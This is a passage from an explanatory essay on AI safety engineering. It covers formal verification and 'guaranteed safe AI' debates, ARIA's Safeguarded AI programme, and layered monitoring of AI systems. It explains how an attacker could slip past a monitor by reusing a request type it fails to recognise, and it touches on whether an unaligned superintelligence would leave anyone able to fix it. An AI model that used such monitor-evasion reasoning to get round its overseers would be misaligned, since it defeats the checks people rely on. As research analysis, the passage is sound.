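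Another commenter suggests aiming for high reliability on narrow tasks, just as car engineers make cars reliable without trying to solve every problem that cars cause. Byrnes compares this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. A car that is 99.99% reliable on the track may have a reliability close to zero in the rain. Ordinary software can also pass its tests and then fail in conditions that the tests didn't cover.

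Byrnes nevertheless thinks that people will need these engineering practices before AIs can take actions that can't be undone. He suspects that the specification would have to describe an AI's motives or disposition instead of its individual actions, and admits that he doesn't know how to write such a specification.

### Proving properties of the system around the model

Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" want proofs that don't depend on understanding the weights. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, argues that above some level of risk developers should have to demonstrate that a system is safe. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann summarises the design as having three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the AI's proposed output meets the specification according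 to the world model. The AI can act on the world only with outputs that pass this check.

In one version, a simple backup controller can take over from the AI. Suppose a learned program drives a vehicle with a top speed of 20 metres per second, and the brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. Stopping from top speed takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the verifier checks ten times a second, the vehicle travels at most 2 metres between checks. The verifier can let the learned program drive while the nearest obstacle is more than 42 metres ahead, and otherwise apply the brakes. The vehicle then won't hit a stationary obstacle, whatever the program's weights are, provided the brakes and sensors work as modelled.

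Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the approach fails because of such assumptions. Proofs apply to symbols, and nobody can describe the world in symbols accurately enough to rule out the most serious dangers. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effect on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. People would also need detailed measurements of the body's starting state and a way to confirm that the machine they are using is the one described in the proof.

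Dickson uses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, to illustrate what proof can do today. Engineers used a formal tool to check its software for internal defects, but had no proof that the rover would land safely. By the figures he cites, about half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore have lowered the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

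Ammann replies that a world model can be useful without being exact, as long as everything in it is true. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is vague but enough to prove that a part with a melting point of 60 degrees won't melt. Guarantees can also be probabilistic, for example that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with events and switch the system to a safer mode when they differ. A reader of Dickson's essay adds that the essay is about proving that a sequence can't harm anyone, whereas supporters of such guarantees proposed something easier, machines that provably can't make certain pathogens.

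seL4 shows that Ammann's kind of vagueness can work, since its proof holds whatever user programs do with the memory they can reach. But the failures of verified software favour Dickson, because people found mistakes in the hardware models for both seL4 and xv6. Engineers design computers to follow written rules. If even models of computers need correction, models of societies or human bodies will need far more.

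The check also has to cover the output that matters. It can use the formula for braking distance to limit how close a vehicle gets to a wall. But when an AI gives someone advice, the danger is in what the person does next, and there is no similar formula for that.

The main public programme on this approach is Safeguarded AI, funded by the British research agency ARIA, and it has moved towards software. In November 2025 its director said in an interview with ARIA (2025) that the programme had abandoned one planned round of funding and would broaden its mathematical tools to areas such as software and hardware verification. In a later update, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, where people can write specifications. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes using AI to produce verified software but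 says that it is no substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

### Monitoring and correction

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that detection matters more than prevention, and that safety will come from several imperfect layers of defence. If a company only refuses dangerous requests, an attacker needs just one answer to succeed. If the company also watches for suspicious requests, the attacker must avoid detection every time. If each request carried an independent 10% chance of being caught, only about 1 attacker in 200 would get through 50 requests.

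The chances may not be independent. If the monitor fails to recognise one type of request, an attacker who uses only that type will get through every time. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and copies of a single model have more in common than those programs did. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests building a reliable system from many AIs that are each aligned 99.9% of the time. Copies with identical weights would give little protection against a shared flaw, like the Shuttle's four computers, which ran identical software.

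Commercial aviation shows what detection and correction can achieve. According to Barak, it now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. The death rate per passenger-kilometre fell about a hundredfold in 50 years, or roughly 9% a year. Barak doubts that AI developers have 50 years. Testing alone could not establish a similar record for an AI in advance. To show with 95% confidence that an AI causes a disaster in fewer than one in 16 million tasks, testers would need about 48 million representative tasks without a disaster.

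Engineers repaired Anthropic's three defects within weeks, without having to prove anything about the whole system. But Claude's ability to recover from small mistakes helped hide the defects from the tests, and the December 2024 workaround hid a worse defect for eight months. Tolerating faults can therefore make them harder to find, unless people also record each fault the system tolerates.

Correcting a failure also requires that people survive it and can still change the system afterwards. Barak thinks that humanity can survive even an unaligned superintelligence, and that monitoring and repair therefore remain useful at every stage. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the first such failure would leave nobody alive to repair the system. The software record can't be used to settle this disagreement, because people were still able to investigate every failure in it.
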